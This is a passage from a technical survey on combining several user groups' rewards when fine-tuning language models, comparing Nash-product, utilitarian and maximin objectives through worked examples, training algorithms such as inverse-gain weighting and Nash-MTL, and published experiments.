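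If the developer draws one person at random from each group, the product is the chance that they all prefer the response to the reference. This assumes that their judgements are independent, which is probably easier to defend for groups because each judgement comes from a different person.

However, the reference response contributes a factor of one half rather than zero, so it is not a disagreement point. The factor approaches zero only as the reward falls without limit, so a response that some group likes less than the reference remains eligible. The slope of log σ is also never above 1, so a badly served group can't get the very large weight it would have under the plain Nash rule.

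The choice of reference can reverse the outcome. In the two-prompt example, a reference worth 0 to both groups favours the compromise, (4, 4). When each group's reference is its own favourite response, worth 10, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line over the relevant range. If the responses start out equally likely and β is 1, each lopsided response then becomes 3.7 times as likely as the compromise. The outcome switches when the reference is worth about 8.1 to each group.

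### When the product turns into a plain sum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine people's rewards for each response with the family

(1/α) · log( average over m of e^(α · r_m(x, y)) )

At α = 0 this becomes the plain average of the rewards. It is also the Nash rule, if one takes e^r as a person's utility and counts gains from zero, because

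log Π_m e^(r_m(x, y)) = Σ_m r_m(x, y)

The exponential has some basis in the Bradley–Terry model. There, the odds of choosing y over y′ are e^(r(x, y)) divided by e^(r(x, y′)), so e^r measures how strongly a response competes with others.

Still, a developer who adopts this utility is back to the utilitarian objective of maximizing total reward. In the two-prompt example, the lopsided responses total 10 and the compromise 8, so the model can favor group 1 on both prompts. The Nash rule is now invariant to shifts in a group's reward instead of changes in its scale. Adding a constant to the reward multiplies the group's exponential utility by a fixed factor, which doesn't affect which policy maximizes the product. Doubling the reward squares the utility, which has the same effect as doubling the group's weight.

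The sum also appears only when the developer takes the product for each response. If the developer averages e^r before multiplying, a coin flip between the two lopsided responses gives each group an average whose logarithm is 9.3, for a total of 18.6. Always giving the same lopsided response totals 10, and the compromise totals 8. The exponential makes an occasional very high reward count for much more than a steady moderate one.

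### What a standard trainer can optimize

A per-response objective gives each response one combined score that doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. Any method that trains on a reward can use this score, and methods that train on rankings can use it after the developer ranks the samples by it.

With a KL penalty, training on the product and training on its logarithm no longer lead to the same policy. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and have products of 16 and 12. At β = 1, training on the product makes the first 55 times as likely as the second, while training on the logarithm makes it 1.33 times as likely. Only the logarithm preserves scale invariance, meaning that rescaling one group's utilities leaves the policy unchanged.

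The baseline for measuring gains also has to be low enough that no response falls below it. If the developer uses the reference policy's average, many individual responses will fall below it, and a response with gains of (−3, −3) will have a higher product than one with gains of (2, 2), 9 against 4. Zhong and colleagues prevent this by using the worst response as the baseline. A transformation whose outputs are always positive, such as the sigmoid, also prevents it.

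In a conversation of several turns, the product can be taken at each turn or over the whole conversation. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes utility applied at each step from utility applied to the total return, and describes the per-step form as appropriate when a bad combination of rewards at one step is harmful in itself. With a product over the whole conversation, the best next turn depends on which group the earlier turns favoured. Many reinforcement learning methods can't handle this because they add immediate and future rewards. Kim and colleagues make the objective a sum again by recording the accumulated rewards and setting each step's reward to the increase in utility it causes. A language model already receives the earlier turns as input, so it has at least some of the information it needs.

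Estimating the per-prompt product requires several responses to each prompt, and multiplying the groups' average rewards over those responses gives a biased estimate. Suppose the model flips a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the trainer draws two responses. Half of the time the responses differ, so the averages are (5, 5) and the product is 25. Otherwise one group's average is zero, and so is the product. The estimate therefore averages 12.5, which is half of the true 25 and less than the compromise's 16. With k samples it averages 25 · (1 − 1/k), so the coin flip scores higher than the compromise on average only with three or more samples. Multiplying group 1's reward for one response by group 2's reward for a different response removes the bias, but with M groups this takes at least M samples per prompt.

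A second bias can come from the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "group" means a batch of responses to one prompt, scores each response against the batch average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that this distorts training when a reward depends on several responses at once, because it rewards each response for beating the others instead of contributing to a joint result. Larger batches don't remove the distortion, but a corrected estimator does.

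For the whole-policy product, the trainer needs each group's average gain over all prompts, because the value of a response depends on what the model does on other prompts. Giving the (10, 0) response slightly more often raises the product if the current average gains are (3, 6), but lowers it if they are (6, 3).

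## Training a language model on the objective

The whole-policy Nash objective depends on averages over all prompts, but a trainer processes only one batch of responses at a time. The inverse-gain weights 1/g_m turn the product of gains into a weighted sum of rewards, which any RLHF trainer can optimize batch by batch as long as it keeps the weights up to date.

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2006 application of Nash bargaining to reinforcement learning, long before its use with language models. In games and robotics, the Nash product is hard to optimize because it doesn't split into a sum of rewards for single steps. A language model that receives one score for each finished response avoids most of this difficulty, and the main remaining problem is the average over prompts.

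### The training loop

The loop below is derived from the first-order condition for the Nash optimum. The experiments later in this section test related methods, not the loop itself.

Before training, the developer samples responses from the reference policy to every training prompt, scores them with each group's reward model, and stores the average score for each prompt and group. Training then repeats these steps:

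1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample several responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score every response with every group's reward r_m.
3. Subtract the stored reference average for the same prompt and group, average the differences over the batch, and use the result to update a running estimate ĝ_m of the group's gain.
4. Set each group's weight to λ_m = w_m / ĝ_m, or 1/ĝ_m if the groups count equally.
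5. Give each response the combined reward Σ_m λ_m · r_m(x, y), treating the weights as constants.
6. Update the policy on the combined reward, with the usual KL penalty of weight β.

For step 6, the developer can use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes responses that score above average more likely and limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the average score, whereas group relative policy optimization (GRPO) calculates it from the batch of responses. With either method, the policy needs only one backward pass per update for any number of groups, because the weights multiply scores, not gradients. Each extra group adds one reward model to run.

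Step 3 compares responses to the same prompt because Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero point on each prompt. Suppose a group's average reward has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, and its rewards for different responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2. With 64 prompts and one response each, the batch average has a standard error of 0.45. Subtracting the stored averages lowers it to 0.25 if the policy has improved equally on every prompt.

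GRPO also needs a change because it normally divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. This cancels the overall size of the weights, which changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. The division also makes prompts whose responses hardly differ in score count as much as prompts whose responses differ a lot, and the whole-policy objective relies on those differences in size to find trades between prompts. Using one standard deviation for the whole batch fixes the second problem, and leaving out the division fixes both.

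### The policy at the end of the loop

If the loop settles down, the final policy is the KL-penalized optimum for its own combined reward. With equal weights, the formula for that optimum gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( Σ_m r_m(x, y) / (β · g_m) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The gains g_m on the right are those of the policy on the left, so the equation describes the answer without directly producing it. But the objective is concave, so any policy that satisfies the equation with positive gains is the Nash optimum, and the KL penalty makes it the only one. The search for the best policy therefore comes down to finding M numbers, one weight for each group.

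In the A/B/C example, suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so the disagreement point is (5.33, 1.67), and β = 1. Under the solution, the model gives A 5 percent of the time, B 93 percent and C 2 percent. The groups gain 0.76 and 0.25, so their weights are 1.32 and 4.06. The weighted rewards are about 13.2 for A, 16.0 for B and 12.2 for C, so B is about 17 times (e^2.85) as likely as A.

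### How the loop goes wrong

Training starts at the reference policy, where every gain is zero and every weight is infinite. In the first few batches, an estimated gain is about as likely to be negative as positive.

If a group's gain g_m is negative, its weight 1/g_m is also negative, and the combined reward favors responses that the group dislikes. This can happen even when the initial weights are sensible. In the example above, suppose the trainer starts with weights of 1.5 and 3, the inverse gains of a policy that always answers B, and trains the policy to convergence before updating the weights. A and B then both have a combined reward of 15, so the model gives each about half of the time. Group 2's value falls to 1.00, its gain is −0.66, and its next weight is −1.5. In the next round the model answers A 99 percent of the time. If the trainer continues like this, the policy settles at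 about 90 percent A, with group 2 still below its disagreement value and its weight still negative.

Noise also distorts the weights when the gains are well above zero, because the average of 1/ĝ isn't 1 divided by the average of ĝ. Suppose a group's true gain is 1 and a batch estimates it as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The weight is then 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 instead of 1. A group therefore gets extra influence just because its rewards are noisier. Running averages over many batches shrink this error, but they make the weights lag behind the policy.

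A more complete repair rewrites the logarithm as a minimum:

log g = min over λ > 0 of (λ · g − log λ − 1)

The derivative of the expression in parentheses is g − 1/λ, which is zero at λ = 1/g, where the expression equals log g. The Nash objective becomes a *saddle-point problem*, in which the policy maximizes and the weights minimize

Σ_m (λ_m · g_m − log λ_m − 1) − β · KL

For fixed weights, the policy's part is ordinary RLHF on the combined reward. For a fixed policy, each weight has its own one-dimensional problem. The gain appears only in the product λ_m · g_m, so an unbiased estimate of the gain gives an unbiased gradient for the policy and for the weights. The trainer can alternate small policy updates with

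log λ_m ← log λ_m + η · (1 − λ_m · ĝ_m)

where η is a small step size. The weight always stays positive. It falls when the group's gain exceeds 1/λ_m and rises when the gain is smaller than that, including when it is negative. In the failed run above, group 2 had a weight of 3 and a gain of −0.66. With η = 0.1, this rule would have raised the weight to about 4.

If no policy improves every group, some weights grow without limit, so the developer can at least detect the problem. Small steps lead to the optimum if the trainer changes the policy's probabilities directly, but not necessarily if it changes a network's parameters. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* lists unstable updates of this kind among the known problems of reinforcement fine-tuning.

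Many developers would also limit the weights. Computing each weight as 1/max(ĝ_m, ε_m) gives a group with ĝ_m below the floor ε_m a large, constant weight. The floor should not go inside the logarithm, because a group below it would then lose all influence, as an earlier section explained. ε_m could be a tenth of the standard deviation of the group's reward, which keeps it in the group's own units.

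None of these repairs helps if the weights change too late. The interference study proposes a controller, COVER, that raises an objective's weight whenever the objective's reward is too weakly correlated with the current update. When the researchers trained a model to write summaries, its coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.246 to 0.053 as the summaries shrank to about four tokens. COVER raised the weight on coverage at every step, up to 68 percent of the total, but coverage ended at the same level as with fixed equal weights. Inverse-gain weights would have the same problem. If a group gives all the sampled responses equally low rewards, the model can't learn from those rewards which responses to give more often, however heavily they are weighted.

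### Solving the first small step

The infinite weights at the start have an exact remedy, because the Nash problem is easy to solve close to the reference policy.

The interference study gives the rule needed here. If a policy takes a small KL-penalized step toward a higher score s, each objective's average reward changes by the step size times the covariance between that reward and s, averaged over prompts. Let s be the combined reward Σ_m λ_m · r_m, with the step size absorbed into the weights, and let G be the matrix of covariances between the groups' rewards under the reference policy. To a close approximation,

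g_m = (Gλ)_m and KL = ½ · λᵀGλ

where (Gλ)_m is the sum of G_mn · λ_n over all groups n. The problem is now to maximize Σ_m log (Gλ)_m while keeping the KL divergence at a small budget κ. Setting the derivatives to zero with a Lagrange multiplier gives

λ_m · (Gλ)_m = 2κ/M for every group m

The product of weight and gain is the same for every group, so the weights are again proportional to the inverse gains. But the developer can now find them before training, using only scored samples from the reference policy, and they make a good warm start.

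With two groups, the solution is to divide each group's reward by its standard deviation and add the results. To check this, let the standard deviations be σ_1 and σ_2 and the correlation between the rewards be ρ. Weights of c/σ_1 and c/σ_2 make λ_m · (Gλ)_m equal to c²(1 + ρ) for both groups. Each group then gains √(κ(1 + ρ)) of its own standard deviations. With κ = 0.02, the gain is 0.14 for a correlation of 0, 0.10 for −0.5, and 0.045 for −0.9.

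So for two groups and a small KL budget, the Nash rule with the reference policy as its disagreement point is the same as a sum of standardized rewards, which an earlier section treated as an alternative to it. It is therefore just as sensitive to rare, terrible responses. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, letting it also give the insult E 1 percent of the time raises the standard deviation of group 2's rewards from 1.25 to 3.39, which cuts the group's weight by nearly two thirds.

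The shortcut fails with three groups. Suppose groups 1 and 2 have identical rewards, group 3's reward is uncorrelated with theirs, and each reward has variance 1. Let a be the total weight on the shared reward and c the weight on group 3's reward. The gains are then a, a and c, and the KL budget fixes a² + c² at 2κ.

The utilitarian rule maximizes 2a + c, which makes a twice as large as c. The Nash rule maximizes 2 log a + log c, so a² is twice c² and a is √2 times c. Maximin sets them equal. With κ = 0.02, the gains are:

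| Rule | Each identical group | Third group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.179 | 0.089 | 2 : 1 |
| Nash | 0.163 | 0.115 | 1.41 : 1 |
| Maximin | 0.141 | 0.141 | 1 : 1 |

Adding up the standardized rewards would give the utilitarian row, because these rewards have equal variances. The Nash weights also take into account that the identical groups help each other. With nine identical groups and one different one, the ratio would be 9 : 1 for the utilitarian rule, 3 : 1 for Nash and still 1 : 1 for maximin. If the developer merged the identical groups into one and kept equal weights, the Nash ratio would fall to 1 : 1 too, so how the developer defines the groups affects even the first step.

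### Bargaining over every update

Navon and colleagues apply the same mathematics to every network update in Nash-MTL, a method for *multi-task learning*, in which one network learns several tasks whose gradients may conflict. With groups in place of tasks, let u_m be the gradient of group m's value with respect to the network's parameters. A small update Δ changes that value by about u_m · Δ. Nash-MTL searches for the update of limited length that maximizes the product of these changes, with no update as the disagreement point.

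The best direction is a weighted sum of the gradients, Δ = Σ_m α_m · u_m, whose weights satisfy

α_m · (Kα)_m = 1 for every m

where K holds the inner products u_m · u_n. This is the small-step equation with gradients in place of rewards. If the gradients are at right angles to one another, each weight is 1 divided by the gradient's length. If the other groups' gradients point against group m's, its weight rises to compensate. With two tasks, the method amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses the version with unequal exponents, which a developer could set to group sizes.

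The two equations differ in how they measure the size of an update. Nash-MTL limits the distance between the old and new parameters, while the small-step solution limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The same KL divergence can correspond to very different distances between parameters, so the methods generally choose different updates. If Nash-MTL also measured the size of an update by KL divergence, the two methods would choose the same update for a policy with a separate adjustable score for every response.

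Nash-MTL did well in its original tests, none of which involved language models. On ten simulated robot tasks, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for plain training of one shared network and 90 percent for ten separate networks. It took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for plain training. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds, with a success rate of 87 percent.

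Scale invariance alone seems to explain a good part of Nash-MTL's advantage. When the networks predicted 11 properties of molecules, joint training on the summed losses was on average 178 percent worse than training separate networks, and Nash-MTL was 62 percent worse. A simple scale-invariant baseline, which minimized the sum of the logarithms of the losses and ignored how the gradients interact, was 78 percent worse but still beat most of the published methods.

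### Why the updates need not add up to the Nash optimum

Nash-MTL doesn't keep track of what each group has gained since training began, because its disagreement point moves to the current parameters after every update. Suppose group 1 has gained 5 and group 2 has gained 0.1, and their current gradients have the same length and are at right angles. The inverse-gain loop gives a unit of group 2's reward 50 times the weight of a unit of group 1's, while Nash-MTL gives both the same weight.

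Nash-MTL also accepts only updates that help every group. Navon and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the losses converge to those of a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small change improves all the tasks at once. If the losses are convex, that point is Pareto optimal. Many policies meet this condition, and the method stops at the first one it reaches. If a model in the A/B/C example answers A half of the time and B the other half, the groups' values are 8 and 1, and any change that helps one group hurts the other, so Nash-MTL stays there. Maximizing the Nash objective with a disagreement point of (0, 0) moves the model to B, where the product of the values is 12 instead of 8, although group 1 loses 2.

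The gap can be small when training starts at the disagreement point. I computed the small-step solution numerically, recomputing the weights after every tiny step. I started from the reference policy, which answers A half of the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The policy ended at about 27 percent A and 73 percent B, close to the Nash optimum of 25 percent A and 75 percent B. Such a close match isn't guaranteed, particularly for a network whose updates are limited by how far its parameters can move.

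The convergence proof assumes that the gradients are linearly independent away from a stationary point. This rules out identical tasks, and groups of users may well have nearly identical rewards. The weight equation still has a solution when tasks are identical, as the three-group example shows, but the proof uses linear dependence between the gradients to identify a stationary point.

### Nash-MTL on language models

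*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* gives the most direct test of Nash-MTL on language models. It compares nine published methods, plus COVER, for training one model on several rewards. The main runs used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO that doesn't limit the size of updates, and the researchers repeated their mathematics experiments with GRPO. Their GRPO version of Nash-MTL computes one gradient for each objective. To find the new weights, it starts from the previous ones, takes 20 steps toward solving the weight equation, and keeps every weight between 10⁻⁸ and 1,000.

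The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers, clear step-by-step structure and short responses. The results depended more on the model than on the method. In this study, *interference* means that one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. Under GRPO, Nash-MTL showed interference on both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with accuracy as the objective that fell. So did nearly every other method, including the equal-weight sum. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only one of the ten methods showed interference. Under REINFORCE on that model, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, but the equal-weight sum did not.

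For a second task, following precise formatting instructions, the study gives full numbers from REINFORCE training of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. They are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.039 | 0.904 ± 0.027 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 ± 0.307 | 0.674 ± 0.072 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |

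Nash-MTL did slightly worse than the equal-weight sum on instructions and better on conciseness. Its helpfulness varied almost ten times as much between runs. The product of the three average final scores was 0.41 for Nash-MTL and 0.45 for the equal-weight sum, so bargaining over each update did not even produce the larger product.

The instability may have occurred because the gradients of the different objectives were nearly perpendicular to each other for much of training. When they are, Nash-MTL roughly divides each gradient by its length. An objective that has stopped improving has a short gradient made up mostly of noise, and the division enlarges that noise.

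These results provide little evidence about the Nash objective. The rewards measured qualities of a response rather than the wishes of different groups. The "helpfulness" reward was a word count capped at 150 words, which directly conflicts with the conciseness reward. The conciseness reward compares each response with the average length so far in training, so it starts at its maximum of 1.0 and no policy can improve on it. The product of gains would have had no valid solution if gains had been measured from the reference policy.

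Weighting rewards is also preferable to weighting gradients because it takes less compute and memory. Nash-MTL needs a backward pass for every group and has to hold all the gradients in memory at once. At 32 bits per number, one gradient takes 6 gigabytes for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 gigabytes for one with 7 billion, so ten groups would need 280 gigabytes for the larger model.

Comparing gradients adds little computation, and the main burden is the extra backward passes and the memory. He and Maghsudi (2025) argue in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* that the comparison is infeasible at this scale, because ten objectives and ten billion parameters require about 10¹² operations. But a backward pass takes roughly four operations per parameter for each token, so 10¹² operations are equivalent to a backward pass over only 25 tokens.

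Their alternative, PAMA, works with rewards and calculates its weights with a formula. A response's *advantage* on an objective measures how much better it did than expected, and PAMA ignores negative advantages. For a single response, the formula then gives the lowest of its advantages across the objectives, which is closer to maximin than to Nash. They report that PAMA beat its competitors on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the interference study, two of the three small models failed to learn the mathematics task with PAMA, and the third hardly changed.

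### Aiming at a target product

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, take a different route to nonlinear objectives. The developer names a target, such as a minimum value for some average of the group values, and the algorithm searches for the policy whose values come closest to it. The averages they allow are

(Σ_m a_m · V_m^p)^(1/p) with p ≤ 1

where the a_m are weights that add up to 1. This is the family from earlier sections that runs from the utilitarian rule, at p = 1, through Nash to maximin. They subtract the KL penalty from every V_m first.

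In each round, the algorithm finds the point in the target set nearest to the average of the values achieved so far and uses the direction from that average to the point as a set of weights. It then trains a policy on the weighted sum of rewards, which is an ordinary RLHF problem because the weights are fixed during the round, and adds the policy's values to the average. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

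The product is the limit of this family as p approaches zero, but Xiong and Singh's formula is undefined at p = 0, and they tested only p = 0.5 and the minimum. Their guarantee for training on a fixed dataset doesn't contain p and mainly requires the target set to be convex. The set of values whose product exceeds a given number is convex, so their argument seems to apply to the product too. Their guarantee for collecting new data during training contains 1/p, so it becomes useless as p approaches zero.

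When the method is applied to the product, the direction toward the nearest target point is proportional to the inverse-gain weights at that point rather than at the current policy. All gains at the target are positive, so the weights stay finite even when training starts from zero gain. In the A/B/C example with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the nearest point to zero gain with a product of 12 is (3.46, 3.46), so the first round weights the groups equally.

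The developer has to choose the target well, though. In that example, without a KL penalty:

| Target product | Closest policy |
|---|---|
| 8 | several, including half A and half B |
| 12 to 22 | B |
| 40 | A 34%, B 66% |
| 89 or more | A |

Policies short of the Nash optimum can meet a target that is too low, and a target that is far too high leads toward the utilitarian choice. Targets somewhat above 12 still lead to B here because B is a sharp corner of the set of possible values. In general, a target is sure to give the Nash policy only if it equals the largest achievable product, which the developer doesn't know in advance. When the target can't be reached, the distance to it also depends on the units of each group's reward, as does the KL penalty inside each value. The method therefore loses scale invariance unless the developer changes the penalty and finds the right target.

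Xiong and Singh trained separate versions of Llama 2 7B for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, then combined them while generating text, so they could search for a target by changing the weights on these objectives without retraining. With p = 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, seven rounds brought the model within 0.015 of the target, compared with 0.103 for the same combination method with fixed weights. Direct training on the nonlinear average ended 1.314 away. That baseline replaced negative rewards with zero, which removes their gradient, and Xiong and Singh suspect this is why it failed.

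Their results for the minimum were less clear than they suggest. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of their two scores was 0.034, against −0.135 for an existing maximin method. For harmlessness and humor, it was 1.097, against 1.146 for the existing method, so their method did worse there on their own measure.

The same trick should work for the Nash optimum. If π_m is a policy trained for group m alone with the same β, the equation for the final policy can be rewritten as

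π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · Π_m (π_m(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^(1/g_m)

A developer who has one trained policy per group could then adjust the M exponents with the update rule for λ_m, without further training. Combining the models one token at a time only approximates the formula, which applies to whole responses. It would also require running the reference model and all M group models for every token, unless the developer afterwards trained a single model to imitate the result.

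## Results against the average and the worst-off group

The earlier sections' findings about the Nash rule came mostly from algebra and small examples, and there is little direct evidence from language models. In a 2022 experiment, people rated statements selected by the Nash, utilitarian and maximin rules, and the ratings showed no reliable difference between the rules. Later studies tried the Nash rule on a toy problem, compared only the other two rules, or used the Nash product only to score results. Nobody appears to have published a large-scale comparison of the three rules on a language model.

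### Three rules choosing among sixteen drafts

Bakker and colleagues report the 2022 experiment in an appendix. They used the consensus system described earlier and changed only the rule that combined the reward model's predictions to pick one of the 16 drafts. They had trained the system on drafts selected under many degrees of inequality aversion, so the training did not obviously favor any of the three rules.

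Participants rated their agreement with the winning statements from 1 to 7. The researchers then scored each statement by the average, the product and the minimum of its ratings. The statements chosen by each rule should have won on that rule's own score, but this didn't happen for any of the three rules. The confidence interval excluded chance in only one comparison. In that comparison, contrary to what was intended, statements chosen by the average had a higher minimum rating than statements chosen by the minimum.

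The experiment was fair in two respects. The participants themselves were the judges, so a rule couldn't win by exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Picking the best of 16 drafts also limits any rule's KL divergence from the original model to log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84.

The experiment probably couldn't have detected a realistic difference between the two rules. Drafts chosen by the average rule won only about 59 percent of comparisons against drafts chosen at random. Detecting a win rate of 59 percent takes about 240 independent comparisons (for an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent significance level). Two rules that often favour similar drafts would produce a win rate much closer to 50 percent, and detecting a win rate of 52 percent takes about 4,900 comparisons.

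The rules do often favour similar drafts. For ratings with average μ and variance σ², the geometric mean is roughly

μ − σ²/(2μ)

At an average rating of 5, the Nash rule would choose a draft with an average 0.1 lower only if its variance were also lower by about 1. This trade-off doesn't matter when every participant rates one draft higher, as happened with a question about banning smoking in the home. Four participants rated the statement chosen by the average rule 5, 7, 3 and 7, and rated an unselected statement from the same model 4, 6, 2 and 4. The chosen statement has the higher average (5.5 against 4), geometric mean (5.21 against 3.72) and minimum (3 against 2).

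Bakker and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the average rule was already helping the strongest dissenters. On questions that divided the group, selecting statements by this rule produced one that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8 percent of rounds, compared with 31.9 percent without selection.

The minimum rule may also have done worse on its own measure because of how the reward model was trained. It learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so each person's scores have an arbitrary zero point. One participant's scores could all be 3 points lower than another's even if both liked the drafts equally. This wouldn't affect the average rule's choice, but the minimum rule would keep favoring the person with the lowest scores, even if that person liked most of the drafts.

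The product has the same problem and also requires positive scores. Bakker and colleagues don't describe how they made the scores positive when they explain the reward model or the comparison. If they added a large constant to every score, the Nash rule would have been nearly identical to the average, as shown in the section on the disagreement point.

### A lottery over statements

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, directly maximize the product of people's expected utilities. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The person's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it, which is always positive and has a natural zero. Their method finds the lottery over complete statements that maximizes the product, then computes the next-token probabilities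 that reproduce this lottery.

The Nash lottery is in the *core*, meaning that no coalition could use only its own share of the probability to make at least one member better off and none worse off. For example, 3 people out of 10 would control 30 percent of the probability and get no utility from the rest. Suppose a coalition of s people out of n could benefit. Each member's expected utility from the coalition's preferred lottery would then be at least n/s times their expected utility from the Nash lottery, and more than that for at least one member. These s ratios would add up to more than n, but by proportional fairness, the ratios for all n people can add up to at most n.

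For a coalition with one member, the core's guarantee is the floor of 1/M of that group's best possible gain. The core protects larger coalitions much better. Suppose nine people want statement X, a tenth wants Y, and each side gets nothing from the other's choice. The Nash lottery picks X 90 percent of the time. The utilitarian rule always picks X, so the tenth person would do better controlling a 10 percent share of the probability. The maximin rule picks X and Y equally often, so the nine would do better controlling their 90 percent share.

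Blair and Larson tested their lottery on 81 artificial statements, each made of four tokens with three options per position. As they made the simulated people more polarized, the Nash lottery stayed in the core, while coalitions could improve more and more on both a uniform lottery and the single statement with the highest total utility. They didn't include a maximin lottery. They had already proved that the Nash lottery is in the core, so the test confirms that their solver works and shows how badly the alternatives can fail, but it provides little evidence about real opinions.

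Using a statement's probability under each person's model as the utility would probably cause problems with full-length statements. Suppose each of five people has a favourite statement that is worth almost nothing to the others, and there is one compromise. The Nash lottery is certain to pick the compromise only if each person's model is at least one fifth as likely to write it as to write that person's favourite. If each statement has 50 tokens, the compromise falls below this limit once its tokens are on average more than about 3 percent less likely than the favourite's. If it is far below the limit, the lottery picks each person's favourite about a fifth of the time, which gives one person's opinion at random instead of a consensus.

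The number of possible statements grows exponentially with length. Blair and Larson suggest choosing whole blocks of text at a time, but they prove that this can lose any fraction of the best achievable product if it excludes the statements that everyone likes.

For real text, they switched to maximin. Using Llama 3.1 8B on three questions, they searched token by token for the statement that best fits the person it fits worst. Their measure is perplexity, which is 1 if a model would have predicted every token with certainty and grows as the text becomes more surprising. The score is the highest perplexity under any of the prompted models, so lower is better:

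| Method | Perplexity for the worst-fitting person |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial statements | 2.87 |
| Search four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, with Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

(The Habermas Machine drafts statements and revises them after participants' criticisms.)

The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search used the same measure that scored the results. Beam search also tends to find predictable text whatever the objective, and no baseline searched simply for likely text to control for this. The original Habermas Machine used a different language model, so Llama would assign its wording a lower probability even if people liked it. The researchers also checked whether such likelihoods predict people's ratings, using 42 participants' opinions on abortion, and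 found the correlation "still somewhat low".

### Average against minimum, without the product

The usual maximin baseline comes from *MaxMin-RLHF*, which in 2024 proposed training on the lowest group value. One successor, Group Robust Preference Optimization, does without separate reward models and shifts weight toward groups with a high training loss. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimization but is a different method.)

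Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared their own rule with the average and the minimum. They trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to answer survey questions on behalf of several groups at once. The groups were countries in one survey and US demographic groups in the other. The training was *federated*, so each group kept its data and sent only rewards to the central server. A group's reward measured how closely the model's answer matched a prediction of that group's answers.

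APPA keeps a running average h_g of each group's reward, between 0 and 1, and gives the group a weight proportional to e^(−h_g/0.1). Like the Nash rule's inverse-gain weights, these weights favor groups with lower scores, but much more strongly. If gains are measured from zero and two groups score 0.8 and 0.7, their Nash weights differ by 14 percent and their APPA weights by a factor of 2.7. Near a score of 0.8, APPA behaves like the isoelastic rule with an exponent of about 8, whereas the Nash rule has an exponent of 1, so APPA's results aren't evidence about the Nash rule.

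On the international survey, when the models predicted the distribution of a group's answers, APPA had the highest average score and the highest minimum (the worst-off group's score) for all three models. Gemma-2-2B, for example, reached an average of 0.861 and a minimum of 0.843. Across the experiments, APPA improved the minimum by up to 28 percent over training on the average. The minimum rule beat APPA in a few comparisons. On the American survey, it gave the smallest model a higher average (0.823 against 0.780), and on a ranking task it gave Llama-3.2-3B a slightly higher minimum (0.294 against 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

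Oddly, training on the minimum usually produced a lower minimum than APPA did. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to each update using only the worst-off group's reward and discarding the others. It may also matter that the formula they build on takes the lowest reward for each response separately, while their score is the lowest of the groups' averages. A model trained with that formula can't make up for a group's loss on one question with a gain on another.

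The effective strength of the KL penalty also differed. APPA's weights add up to 1, but its formula also divides by the number of groups, so with ten groups its reward is about a tenth the size of the plain average. The researchers left the rest of the training objective unchanged, which made the same KL penalty about ten times as strong relative to the reward. The method switches to the plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, which removes this difference late in training. The predictions that supplied the rewards also served as the correct answers in the evaluation. The results therefore show which rule optimizes these predictions best, and people in the groups might rank the models differently.

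Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a welfare function that does include the Nash rule as a special case, but they apply it to data collection. An AI model guesses each simulated user's preferences, and a limited budget pays for true labels on some of the comparisons. A user's utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels, and each further improvement for that user gets a weight of

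(U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The average corresponds to ρ = 1 and the Nash rule to ρ = 0. The main experiments compare ρ = 1 with ρ = −5, but the ρ = −5 setting also doubles the weight of a chosen group, so the two settings differ in both ρ and group weights. With ρ = −5 and the doubled weight, buying 20 percent of the true labels closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in predictive quality between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on true labels.

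The Nash setting (ρ = 0) would have been hard to tell apart from the average here. A user whose labels are all 50–50 guesses has a utility of 0.75, and one with perfect labels has a utility of 1. At ρ = 0, the first user's weight is only 1.2 times the second's, compared with 3 times at ρ = −5. The added constant of 0.5 is part of the reason, since the ratio at ρ = 0 would be 1.33 without it.

The training studies from earlier sections don't compare a Nash objective with the average and worst-off-group objectives for one model shared by several groups. *TriAlign* personalizes its responses, and the Nash-MTL experiments balanced qualities of a response, not the interests of different groups. Zhong and colleagues support their theory with a simulation.

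### The product as a score

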